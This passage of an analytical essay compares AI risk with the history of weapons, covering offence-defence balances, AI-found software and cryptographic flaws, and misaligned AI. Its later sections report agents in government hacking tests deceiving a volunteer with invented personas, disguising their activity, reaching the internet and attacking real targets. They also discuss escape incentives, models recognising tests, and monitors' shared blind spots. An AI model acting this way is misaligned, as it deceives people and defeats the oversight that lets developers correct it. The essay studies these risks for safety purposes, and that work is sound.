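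A historian who knew about both groups could infer that a surviving planet is more likely to be one of the safer ones, but there would still be an 18% chance of living on a dangerous planet. Philosophers disagree about whether even this reassurance is justified, since nobody could have found themselves on a planet that had not survived.

This argument applies most strongly to threats that would leave no survivors. Most nuclear wars would probably leave some, so the peace since 1945 is real evidence, though weaker than it looks. Near misses help because survivors can observe them and study what went wrong, but the record is incomplete. Governments hide many of them, and the story of B-59 became widely known only in 2002. A few years without an AI catastrophe would be even weaker evidence, because the systems in use at the end would be much more capable than those at the beginning.

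### How a dangerous technology becomes permanent

Waiting for better evidence is also risky, because society may come to depend on the technology in the meantime. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) uses the history of the atomic bomb to explain how this happens. In 1945 leading scientists and many politicians wanted international control of atomic energy, and some called for world government. But Truman was only half persuaded that the bomb threatened humanity's survival, and Stalin seems never to have considered the possibility. By the time the danger was widely recognised, armies, alliances and careers depended on nuclear weapons, which made the weapons difficult to give up.

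This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control when people know least about its effects. Leaders also thought the bomb made major wars less frequent but the worst war far more destructive. This trade appealed to each generation because its government received most of the benefit and left most of the risk to its successors. If the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year, a president with a four-year term faces a risk of about 4%, which may seem worth taking for peace in the meantime. Over a century, the same policy has a 63% chance of ending in nuclear war.

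The same could happen with AI if each new system brings obvious benefits and only a small additional risk. Companies and governments would have reason to proceed each time, even if continuing indefinitely would probably end in disaster. The argument is stronger if safety needs constant work on every new system, with a fresh chance of failure each time, than if researchers can end the danger by solving misalignment permanently.

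States can escape lock-in. South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons, and the world's largest chemical arsenals no longer exist. But South Africa's leaders had come to see their nuclear weapons as a burden, and most armies had lost interest in chemical weapons. AI is likely to become more useful as it becomes more dangerous, so governments may find it harder to give up with each year they wait.

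## Does new technology favour attackers or defenders?

The offence-defence balance compares the cost of a successful attack with the cost of defending against it, and writers usually give it as a ratio. If an invader has to spend $3 million to overcome $1 million of defences, the balance is 3:1 and favours the defender. A balance of 1:2 favours the attacker. Treaties and inspections matter less when defence is cheap relative to attack. A hospital that can block an attack for a tenth of what the attack costs can stay fairly safe without anyone's cooperation, but even a rich and well-run country will struggle if blocking an attack costs ten times as much as launching it.

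### Jervis's two variables

Jervis thought the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage, and on whether a state's neighbours can tell its defensive arms from offensive ones.

Whether technology favours attackers or defenders affects how arms races develop. Suppose each state can cancel out a dollar of its rival's new spending with 50 cents. If one state spends an extra $100 million, its rival responds with $50 million, and the first state responds to that with $25 million. The race dies out after the two have spent about $200 million in total. If cancelling out a dollar takes two dollars, each response is twice as large as the last, and the race continues until one state runs out of money or attacks.

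If armies do better by attacking than by waiting, a government that fears war in a crisis has a reason to strike first, and its rival knows this. In 1914 many European leaders believed that the first army to move could win quickly. They were wrong, because trenches and machine guns favoured defenders. Jervis thought that if the leaders had known this, each army would have dug in at home and nobody would have felt pressed to move first.

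A rival that can see that new arms are useless for attack doesn't need to respond to them. Forts are the clearest case because they can't move. But many weapons that look defensive can support an attack. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences to cover its troops. Nuclear weapons make defence even harder to tell from offence. A system that shields cities from missiles is threatening, because a government that no longer fears retaliation is freer to strike first.

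Combining the two variables gives four possible situations.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Rivals can't tell offensive arms from defensive ones** | Most dangerous: states race to arm and have reason to strike first, as in Europe before 1914 | States still alarm each other, but can be safe with modest forces, as in most of history |
| **Rivals can tell** | States can arm without threatening anyone, but aggression may pay; a build-up gives warning | Safest: states can protect themselves, and aggressors reveal themselves by what they buy |

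Jervis put Europe before 1914 in the most dangerous box because of what its leaders believed. He thought it would have been in the safest box if they had understood the weapons they already had.

AI that searches software for flaws belongs in the top row, because a criminal and a security team can run the same program. It is much harder to say whether it belongs on the left or the right.

### What happens when both sides spend more

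Most writers have treated the balance as a product of geography and the weapons of the day. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, showed that it can also change because both sides invest more. An invader can go round a wall that covers only half a border, so doubling the wall's length makes it much more than twice as useful. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and the German army exploited the gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think France might have done noticeably better if both countries had had twice as much to spend.

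They apply the same idea to software. Suppose a system contains N flaws that nobody has found yet. An attacker puts in enough effort to find A of them, and the defender enough to find D. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is

E[S] = min(N, A) × [N − min(N, D)] / N.

The first term is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. The minimums are there because neither side can find more flaws than exist. If there are ten flaws and each side finds two, the attacker can expect to have found 1.6 that the defender missed. That number rises to 2.5 if each side finds five, then falls to 1.6 at eight and zero at ten.

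Better tools for finding software flaws help the attacker at first and the defender later. When both sides find few flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so the attacker can use most of those it finds. Once the defender has found nearly all the flaws, hardly any are left to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where a large enough defending army can hold every point on the front.

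The pattern depends on defenders being able to cover everything, which missile defence probably can't do. If ten incoming missiles each face one interceptor with an 80% chance of stopping it, two get through on average. With a hundred of each, twenty get through. To stop them all, the defender would need so many interceptors that they would start to get in each other's way.

The software model leaves out several things that matter for AI. It assumes that the flaws attackers find are unrelated to the flaws defenders find, but if both use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same ones, which helps the defender. It also assumes that programmers add no new flaws, but in practice defenders have to find flaws faster than programmers create them. Most importantly in 2026, it assumes that a flaw is fixed as soon as a defender finds it.

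### Does the balance ever change much?

Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, argued that history gives little support to the expectation that AI will upset the balance between attackers and defenders. The cost of computing has fallen about ten-million-fold since the 1970s, yet hackers have neither disappeared nor taken over the internet. Sequencing a human genome has become about a million times cheaper without any noticeable rise in biological attacks. War deaths per capita rose and fell sharply between 1400 and 2013 but had almost no long-run trend. His tentative explanation is that every attacker is also a defender. An invader has to hold the land it takes and a hacker needs good security too, so a technology that helps attack more than defence, or the reverse, may not change who wins.

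Tabarrok has also argued that defenders spend more when they have more to lose. If $10,000 worth of drones can destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier, a navy will buy any counter-measure that works and costs less than its carriers. Accurate rifles made it much easier to shoot a president from a distance, and the Secret Service responded with armoured cars and bulletproof glass. The value of what an attacker could destroy is therefore only an upper limit on what a new weapon costs its targets.

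This is a good reason not to assume that the targets of a new weapon will do nothing. But the Secret Service has plenty of money and only one president to protect, while a small hospital may have millions of dollars at stake and nobody on staff who can secure its computers. Many defences, like vaccination, also protect people who haven't paid for them, so each person has a reason to let others pay. Without a government or some other body to collect the money, people may buy much less protection than would be worthwhile for them as a group. Tabarrok's argument therefore depends partly on whether institutions can organise and pay for defence.

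His first explanation also has an important exception. In a comment on the essay, Wei Dai pointed out that someone who wants to destroy the world with an engineered disease isn't trying to defend anything. Gwern, another commenter, added that the historical record can't include feasible weapons that nobody has had a reason to build.

In a longer reply, *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, O'Keefe objected that deaths in war don't measure the balance between offence and defence. A strong defence can make wars longer and bloodier, as it did in the First World War. He suggested looking at territory instead. Russia, Canada, China and the United States hold about 30% of the world's land, and he is nearly certain that the four most powerful groups of 100,000 years ago held less than 1%. Over the long run, then, strong groups have been able to conquer weak ones. Even if the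 balance is stable on average, an advantage that lasts a few years can be enough to destroy a society permanently. O'Keefe was thinking mainly of an AI takeover, but the point also applies to the conquest of the Aztecs.

### Have easier attacks meant more wars?

If Jervis is right, wars should be more common when attackers have the advantage. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, Fearon (1997) tested this on Europe's great powers. Classifying every weapon as offensive or defensive seemed hopeless to him, so he judged the balance by how wars went. Long wars of siege and attrition suggest that defenders had the advantage, while short wars with decisive battles suggest that attackers did.

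By this measure, defenders had the advantage between 1648 and 1789, when improved fortresses could hold up an army for months. The great powers fought each other 20 times in that period, or 0.14 times a year, and the median war lasted six years. Between 1815 and 1913, when armies were larger and more mobile, they fought each other only four times, or 0.04 times a year, and the median war lasted about five months. Wars were less than a third as frequent when attacking was easier, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

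Fearon argues that easy attacks make war riskier for those who start it. Suppose a ruler values a share x of the region's territory at √x, so that losing a province hurts more than gaining one helps. A war with equal chances of total victory and total defeat is worth 0.50 to this ruler. If stalemate, with half the territory each, is a third equally likely outcome, the war is worth 0.57. The ruler should therefore be more willing to fight when fortresses make stalemate possible. Before the French Revolution, no monarch of a major power lost the throne because of a lost war. A study Fearon cites found that between 1815 and 1975, 44% of governments that started and lost a war were violently replaced during the war or within three years of its end.

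Four wars are too few to prove much, and the Revolution also made rulers answer to their own people for military failures. Some of Fearon's other evidence supports Jervis. Of 67 wars between states since 1815, 59 involved countries that shared a border or had less than 150 miles of water between them, and distance makes attacking harder. Fearon concluded that changes in military technology, except for nuclear weapons, have mattered less than other causes of war.

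The harm to states may also not rise steadily as attack gets easier. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, by Trager and colleagues, models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. In the model, states do best when defence is much easier, because a small force is enough to keep the peace. They do less well when attack is much easier, since war is likely, but the wars tend to be short and do relatively little damage. They do worst when the attacker has a moderate advantage, because they have to arm heavily to deter each other and any wars they fight are long and destructive.

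If this model is right, a defensive technology that only partly removes an attacker's advantage could leave both states worse off. But the model describes wars in which the losing state suffers little, so it gives little reason to feel safer about nuclear weapons. Neither model is much use for understanding terrorists, who have no throne or territory to lose.

### The case for speeding up defence

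Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has proposed "defensive acceleration". Like Bostrom, he wants protective technologies to arrive before dangerous ones. This is attractive partly because it requires less agreement than a treaty or a ban. Governments would struggle to control every machine that makes DNA, but starting a pandemic would be much harder if everyone could quickly get vaccines and treatments. Governments also can't stop criminals from using AI to hack, but they can make sure that security teams have AI at least as good. Attackers who expect to fail may not try. OpenAI has described its Rosalind Biodefense programme as an attempt to advance this approach in biology.

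A 2026 essay in The Course Correct accepts much of this but argues that its supporters make a basic mistake in treating the offence-defence balance as a single thing. Each balance is specific to an attacker, a defender and an objective, so two rivals have at least two balances between them, one for each direction of attack.

The essay imagines two countries called Countryland and Nationplace. Nationplace is mountainous, so Countryland has to spend three times as much to seize half of it as Nationplace spends defending it, a balance of 3:1. Countryland is exposed and Nationplace has built its forces for attack, so in the other direction the balance is 1:6. Multiplying the two gives what the essay calls the compound balance:

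3:1 × 1:6 = 3:6 = 1:2.

For every $1 million Nationplace spends, Countryland needs $3 million to attack or $6 million to defend. Attacking therefore costs Countryland half as much as defending, while Nationplace has a threefold advantage when it defends and a sixfold advantage when it attacks. Both countries have a reason to prefer attack, even though the mountains make Nationplace very hard to invade.

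Suppose Countryland builds a wall that improves its own defence from 1:6 to 1:1. The compound balance becomes 3:1, and both countries have more reason not to attack. But a third country, Stateground, has biological weapons that it has never used because the disease might spread back across the border. The wall removes that fear. If the compound balance between Countryland and Stateground is now 1:50, the geometric mean of the two balances is √(3 × 1/50), or roughly 1:4, which favours attack across the region. Countryland might have done better by forming an alliance with Stateground, and the essay concludes that "peace comes from statecraft rather than innovation."

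The example is contrived, and by the essay's own account nobody knows the right way to combine several balances into one. But the problem is real, because a missile defence that protects against one kind of attack can make it safer for its owner to launch another kind. The conclusion still goes too far because, as Jervis argued, good defences can make statecraft easier.

The essay also concedes that defensive technology is more promising where everyone knows who the attacker will be, as with a lone bioterrorist. The case for defensive acceleration is therefore strongest when the threat comes from criminals and terrorists. Between great powers, the same inventions can alarm rivals unless governments explain them, share them or agree to limits.

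### A record year for software flaws

Computer security is the best current test of these ideas, because AI became much better at it in 2026 and people are measuring the results. In April, Anthropic restricted access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. The reverse would have been better for defenders, who mainly need to find flaws before attackers do.

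OpenAI later took a similar approach. In September, it said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would have the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Both companies were trying to give defenders a head start. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reported that an industry letter in August called this period the "defenders' window", although the signatories also expected more attacks, and more complicated ones, within months.

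The number of recorded security flaws has grown sharply. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 that year by 13 November, while another tracker counted 48,150 in all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the increase to AI. Anthropic was credited with only 442 of the flaws, about 0.5%, so most of the searching was happening elsewhere. VulnCheck estimated that attackers exploit about 1.4% of flaws, the same share as before.

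If the share of flaws that attackers used stayed at 1.4% while the total rose from 48,150 to 100,222, the number they used roughly doubled, from about 670 to about 1,400. This is consistent with Google's figures, in which the number of exploitations grew by almost 100%, according to *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw being discovered* (Woollacott, 2026).

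This doesn't show that AI has mainly helped attackers. Many of the newly recorded flaws had probably been in the software for years, and they can't be fixed until someone finds them. Poireault (2026) reported in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* that about 1% of flaws discovered with AI were known in July to have been exploited, and that a VulnCheck researcher thought AI was so far helping people who look for flaws more than people who exploit them. These counts also don't measure damage, since one break-in at a power company could matter more than a thousand elsewhere. Still, if both sides are finding more flaws and attackers are exploiting more of them, that is what Garfinkel and Dafoe's model predicts for the early stage, before defenders have found most of the flaws.

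### Finding flaws or fixing them

Whether defenders reach the later stage depends on whether flaws get fixed. Anthropic publishes a ledger of flaws that its AI has found. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, published by Infosecurity Magazine in November, describes a critical review by VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Only about 4% of the total had a recorded fix.

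Repairs are slow because somebody has to confirm that the reported flaw is real, change the program without breaking anything else, and release a new version, which every organisation that uses the program then has to install. A few volunteers maintain some of the world's most widely used software, and an AI system can send them more reports in a week than they used to get in a year.

A small change to Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula shows how much this matters. Let r be the share of discovered flaws that defenders fix in time. As long as neither side has found everything, the attacker's expected number of usable flaws becomes

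A × (1 − r × D/N).

If defenders fix half of the flaws they find among the same ten, the attacker can use 1.8 when each side finds two, 3.75 when each finds five, 4.8 when each finds eight, and 5 when both find all ten. In this version of the model, if defenders fix half or fewer of the flaws they find, better search tools on both sides keep helping the attacker until both have found every flaw. At the 4% fix rate in Anthropic's ledger, the attacker could still use 9.6 of the ten at that point.

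That last figure is too pessimistic. Many of the reports may lead to repairs later, and the formula counts all flaws as equally useful to attackers, who exploit very few of them. Defenders can therefore do well with a low repair rate if they know which flaws attackers are using and fix those first. In 2021 the US cybersecurity agency CISA began publishing a list of flaws that attackers were exploiting, and gave federal agencies deadlines to fix them. Such a list costs little compared with a frontier AI model, and it becomes more valuable as the number of flaws grows.

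For now, organising repairs seems to be more of a bottleneck than finding flaws, at least for the software in Anthropic's ledger. This supports the view that institutions determine how much harm a capability does, provided that "institutions" includes software firms, hospital IT departments and groups of volunteers. This may change. AI can already write code, and if it learns to write and test reliable repairs, much of the backlog could disappear without any political reform, though somebody would still have to install the repairs. In June, intelligence agencies warned that AI-powered attacks on advanced systems could be months away, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. They told company boards that leaders needed not only to have security controls but also to be confident that the controls would work in a real incident.

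### The cryptography disclosures

Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private and proves who sent a message, is the largest example of the repair problem. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each of them, working separately, had discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security depends on. Both companies made their discoveries during tests of models they had not released. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so organisations can't remove them by correcting a few lines of code and have to replace the affected methods wherever they use them.

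The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public, and that they had reported them to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose. They named no algorithms and are keeping their methods secret, which lengthens what Toner calls the adaptation buffer. But they pointed out that laboratories outside the United States are doing research too. Two companies made such discoveries separately, which suggests that a third could as well, although they did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses.

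A replacement already exists. In 2016 NIST, the US standards agency, began a public competition for cryptography that could resist quantum computers, and it published the first finished standards in 2024. The new findings do not affect those standards, which rely on different mathematics. Work meant to counter quantum computers turned out to be useful against a threat that hardly anyone had planned for. This is some of the best evidence for building general capacity instead of trying to predict each threat.

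It also involved some luck. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how Mythos Preview helped researchers find a much better attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme also designed to resist quantum computers. The attack affected no systems in production. If AI had found a similar weakness in the finished standards, governments would have had nothing ready to switch to.

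The remaining work is mostly organisational. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their switch to take several more years, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems done sooner. They have money, skilled engineers and early knowledge of the problem. Banks, ministries and hospitals that run old equipment will probably take longer. Switching also cannot protect encrypted messages that somebody has already recorded.

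The official warnings were also hard to interpret. On 2 December, the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The same day, it and two other federal bodies said in a joint statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat, as The Rupture Brief (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed*. Both can be true if the danger is serious but some way off, though a hospital manager deciding what to pay for next year may reasonably have wanted a clearer answer.

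### Why biology is harder

A software company can send a fix to a billion phones overnight at almost no cost per phone, but a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and given to people one at a time. In January 2020, Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within about two days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence. Testing and production then took most of the year, while the virus spread on its own, and American regulators authorised the vaccine in December.

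The later stage of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model may never arrive in biology. A program contains a limited number of flaws, and defenders can hope to find most of them, but nobody can list every pathogen someone might design. In a comment on Tabarrok's essay, Chris Said argued that hundreds of new viruses might require hundreds of vaccines, and that the immune system limits how well one vaccine can work against many of them. People also can't replace a vulnerable body the way a bank can replace its encryption.

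Amodei thinks future technology could shift the balance in biology towards defence. The most promising approach is probably to block the routes by which diseases spread, because there are far fewer routes than possible diseases. Clean indoor air and good masks would work against many pathogens that nobody has identified yet, and they can't be used to attack another country. Governments could install air filters in schools and stockpile masks before an attack, but they would have to keep paying for them in years without one.

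## Where does the comparison with weapons fail for misaligned AI?

Clean air would protect a school from an engineered pathogen whether a terrorist or a misaligned AI system had released it. Many defences work against both misuse and misalignment, which is why Kapoor and Narayanan, in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute on AI as "normal technology", recommend largely the same ones for each. Better-protected power grids and more secure software would limit the damage any AI system could do. If such defences are enough, Nielsen can treat loss of control as another case of concentrated destructive power, and most of what states have learned from weapons still applies.

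Toner is more doubtful. She leaves AI takeover out of her argument for adaptation buffers because people have long experience with bad actors getting better tools but no experience with machines more capable than they are.

### Getting round obstacles

A missile goes where somebody aims it, but a misaligned AI system could pick its own targets and change its approach when something blocks it. It could be dangerous without hating anyone. Sienicki and Sienicki explain that more computers, money and freedom to act would help with almost any task, so a system might try to get them whatever its task was. If people tried to take them away, the system could try to stop those people so that it could finish its task. Whether this happens depends on the system and its constraints, and Sienicki and Sienicki don't think every capable AI system must seek power or resist correction.

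The best reply is that weapons can escape their owners' control too. A pathogen copies itself without instructions and can evolve to evade a vaccine. But a pathogen needs a great many infections to evolve past a defence, whereas an AI system can read about the defence and plan a way around it. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, was testing agents' hacking skills when one submitted malicious code to a real software project. After someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

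Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that a system with dangerous aims would get enough power to matter. In a famous thought experiment, an AI system told to make paperclips seizes the world's resources to make more of them. They argue that a system would have to prove itself on smaller jobs long before anyone gave it that much responsibility. A robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal, and its owner would then shut it down and redesign it.

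This is convincing for a clumsy system, but less so for one that behaves well on small jobs because people are checking. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that leading models already show some deception, but they call it "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, and expect better AI to help developers detect it.

### What would deter an AI system?

When nuclear deterrence works, it is because each government knows who would retaliate and has cities to lose. Criminal law deters people who fear prison. But if an AI system copied itself onto computers around the world, investigators might struggle to tell which copy had done what, and nobody knows what threat would deter it.

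Suppose a system weighs risks as a gambler would. Escaping human control is worth 100 to it, and an attempt has a 10% chance of success. If failure costs it 20, the attempt is worth

0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 20 = −8,

so it does better by behaving. But if its developer already plans to replace it in six months, failure may cost it only 5. The attempt is then worth 5.5, and the threat of shutdown no longer deters it.

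Developers can still cut the chance of success. If they cut it from 10% to 2%, the attempt is worth −2.9 even to a system with that little to lose. Unlike police dealing with a criminal, developers can also run an AI system through the same situation thousands of times and examine its internal workings, although researchers can't yet interpret most of what they find there.

Governments can also deter the people responsible. A company that faces ruinous fines if its system escapes has a good reason to contain it. Institutions therefore still have a role, but Kapoor and Narayanan concede that this kind of deterrence has a limit. A company could become so large that its mistake destroyed civilisation, and bankrupting it would not undo the harm. Governments might also deter one another from building such systems, but they would still need a way to stop a system that somebody had already built.

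### Failures that people survive

In 1954 two Comet airliners broke up in flight. Investigators put another Comet in a tank of water, varied the pressure in its cabin until the metal split, and traced the crashes to fatigue. Manufacturers then changed how they built aircraft. Engineers have made many technologies safer by investigating failures like these, which is possible only if people survive to investigate.

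Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that nobody can learn to control superintelligence this way. They compare the problem to launching a space probe. Engineers can test a probe on the ground for years, but they can't retrieve it after launch, and space differs from the test chamber in ways they may not have foreseen. Similarly, researchers can safely study only AI systems that couldn't overpower their developers, and a system that could would be in a different situation from the ones they studied.

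*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which Yudkowsky and Soares helped to write, predicts human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods. It also says AI could pass through the range of human ability quickly. In about a year, programs that play the board game Go went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. If AI became uncontainable that quickly, there would be little time for accidents that people could learn from.

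There may be more warning than this suggests. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, sort loss of control by how much harm it does and how hard the harm is to stop. The mildest cases, deviations, cause some harm but are fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is hard to contain, perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control is permanent, as in human extinction. If developers saw many deviations and one or two bounded cases, they could study them before a strict loss of control occurred.

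What engineers learned from testing the Comet airliner in a tank might not carry over to AI, because the aircraft could not recognise a test. *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, by an OpenAI researcher who was also an early developer of the proof checker Lean, argues that models have become so good at recognising their circumstances that developers are losing the ability to observe how they would behave unwatched. It predicts that models will seem aligned increasingly often when they are not.

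Suppose, for illustration, that one system in ten is misaligned, and that a test catches 90% of misaligned systems and passes every aligned one. A system that passes then has only about a 1% chance of being misaligned. But if four-fifths of the misaligned systems recognise the test and behave well during it, the test catches only 18% of all misaligned systems. A system that passes then has about an 8% chance of being misaligned, only slightly lower than the 10% chance before the test.

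Sienicki and Sienicki instead object that arguments that AI will cause extinction often skip steps. People live in many places and circumstances, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and recovery would all fail. Evidence that one would fail is not evidence that the others would. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that a superintelligence could foresee each escape route and close it. Experience with earlier technologies can't settle this disagreement, because none of them could plan.

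Even a modest chance of permanent loss makes falling behind more dangerous. A society that falls behind criminals' use of AI for two years has two bad years and can then catch up, but the same delay could lead to permanent loss if nobody can ever bring an AI system back under control.

### Using AI to guard AI

Developers increasingly use AI to monitor AI, which has no parallel in guarding plutonium. In 2026 Anthropic found four incidents in which its models had reached the open internet during hacking tests, although the models had been told the tests were offline simulations. It then searched its records for others. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, Claude reviewed them, and the search turned up nothing else as serious. People could not have read that many transcripts quickly enough to be useful. But the result depends partly on the judgment of a model from the family under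 investigation.

Extra monitors help less if they share a weakness. Suppose one harmful action in five exploits a blind spot that all the monitors share because they are copies of one model. Even if each monitor catches 90% of the other harmful actions, two monitors together miss about 21% of all harmful actions, and a third lowers this only to about 20%. Without the shared blind spot, two would miss 1%.

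Organisations face a similar problem with their staff. A bank can't be sure that every employee is honest, so it limits what each can do alone and keeps records that somebody else checks. Kapoor and Narayanan want developers to treat AI systems in much the same way. They suggest giving a system only the access its task needs, making its actions reversible, and using automatic cut-offs. Simpler and more reliable AI systems could oversee more capable ones. Stix and colleagues also favour limits on where a system works, what it can reach and what it may do, because researchers understand these limits better than a model's inclinations.

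There is some encouraging evidence about the models themselves. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. They found no confirmed case, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to take part. Refusals hinder the research, but researchers can see them. Developers have since released much more capable models, so the result is only a limited guide to how the models they would now use as guards would behave.

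### A treaty would still need a method

The United States and the Soviet Union worked together to eradicate smallpox during the Cold War. They already had a vaccine that worked, whereas nobody has an equivalent for misalignment.

Diplomats can't negotiate a technical solution to misalignment. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes what one might involve in *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations* (2025). Researchers would first have to get a system to follow instructions in situations where it can't do serious harm and people can check its work, and make sure that it wasn't pretending. They would also need to understand how its behaviour carries over to new situations, well enough to be confident that it would still follow instructions when disobedience could be catastrophic.

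Governments can negotiate the conditions in which researchers look for a technical solution. An agreement could give researchers more time, let rival companies share what they learn, and give outsiders a say in whether a solution is good enough. Bensinger and colleagues go further and say that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban on building superintelligence. So the people most pessimistic about the technical problem propose a political remedy that would require more of governments than any arms control treaty has.

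*Personal Statement on AI Risk* welcomes outside oversight and coordination but warns that developing AI at a more careful pace won't limit the long-term risk enough. Five more years of testing may produce little except false confidence if models can always tell when they are being tested, but those years could be decisive if researchers can learn to read a model's aims from its internal workings.

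### When a shared danger helps rivals cooperate

A weapon usually threatens one side more than the other, which is why states want it. A misaligned AI system could harm the side that built it as well as its rival. A simple game shows how this can change the incentives to race.

Two countries each decide whether to race to build powerful AI or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 5. The winner of a race gets 10 and the loser gets 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, and if only one races, it wins. But any race, even by one country alone, has a probability p of ending in a catastrophe worth −100 to both. A country that races against a rival that holds back can therefore expect

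(1 − p) × 10 − 100p = 10 − 110p.

| What the two countries do | Expected payoff to the first | If p is 1% | If p is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| First races, second holds back | 10 − 110p | 8.9 | −1 |
| First holds back, second races | −100p | −1 | −10 |
| Both race | 5 − 105p | 3.95 | −5.5 |

When p is 1%, each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and end up slightly worse off than if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Amodei described among AI companies. Once p passes about 4.5%, racing against a rival that holds back yields less than 5, so neither country has a reason to race if it trusts the other to hold back. Mutual racing is also stable, because a country that stops alone still faces the risk of catastrophe and gives up its chance of winning.

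Which of the two outcomes they reach depends on trust. In this game, holding back is the better choice if a country thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is greater than

(1 − p) / 21p.

If racing carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, each country has to be about 90% sure that the other will cooperate before it does so too. At a 10% risk it needs to be only 43% sure, and at 20% only 19%. Cooperation needs less trust as the race becomes more dangerous, so the imperfect inspections that arms controllers have always had to accept could be good enough.

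This works only if both countries believe in the danger. Suppose one puts p at 10% and the other at 1%. The sceptic will race whatever the other does. The worried country knows this and thinks the race is a terrible idea, but it races too, because it expects −5.5 from racing and −10 from holding back alone. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises AI forecasts for neglecting how people respond to their interpretation of a situation, as when depositors ruin a sound bank because they think it is about to fail. A government may dismiss a true warning if it suspects its rival of exaggerating the danger to slow it down.

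Fear of losing can also undo the effect. If a country values defeat at −50 instead of 0 because it thinks losing would mean subjugation, then at a 10% risk it has to be 82% sure that its rival will hold back before holding back itself makes sense, up from 43%. Two governments could agree about the danger of misalignment and still race because each fears losing to the other.

Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that the game describes most AI accidents. They think careless use of AI will mainly hurt the country that allows it, and they compare it to nuclear power, which, unlike nuclear weapons, never produced an arms race. If a catastrophe in the game hit only the country that raced, each country would do best to hold back once the risk exceeded about 4.8%, regardless of what its rival did, and neither would need a treaty. This is a fair point about a faulty hospital system, but it doesn't fit an AI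 system that can copy itself across borders, and they leave military AI out of their analysis.

### What AISI found in 2026

Both sides need evidence they can accept before they will believe in a shared danger, and some of the best so far comes from AISI's July incident. To compare two simulated computer networks, AISI had seven models try to break into them in 122 runs. In ten of the runs, agents left the task and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

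In the most serious case, an agent invented several people and used them to pressure a volunteer to accept its malicious code. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but deception was one of the ways it tried to solve the puzzle AISI had set. One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used its accounts.

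UK AISI urges caution in interpreting these results. It had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking, as evaluators often do to measure a model's capabilities. Mistakes in the instructions made some runs look impossible to solve by permitted means. It is also unclear whether the agents understood that their targets were real. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to complete the task. AISI later replayed the scenario and described the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person didn't lower its rate of attacks, although the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so the improvement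 is hard to interpret. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

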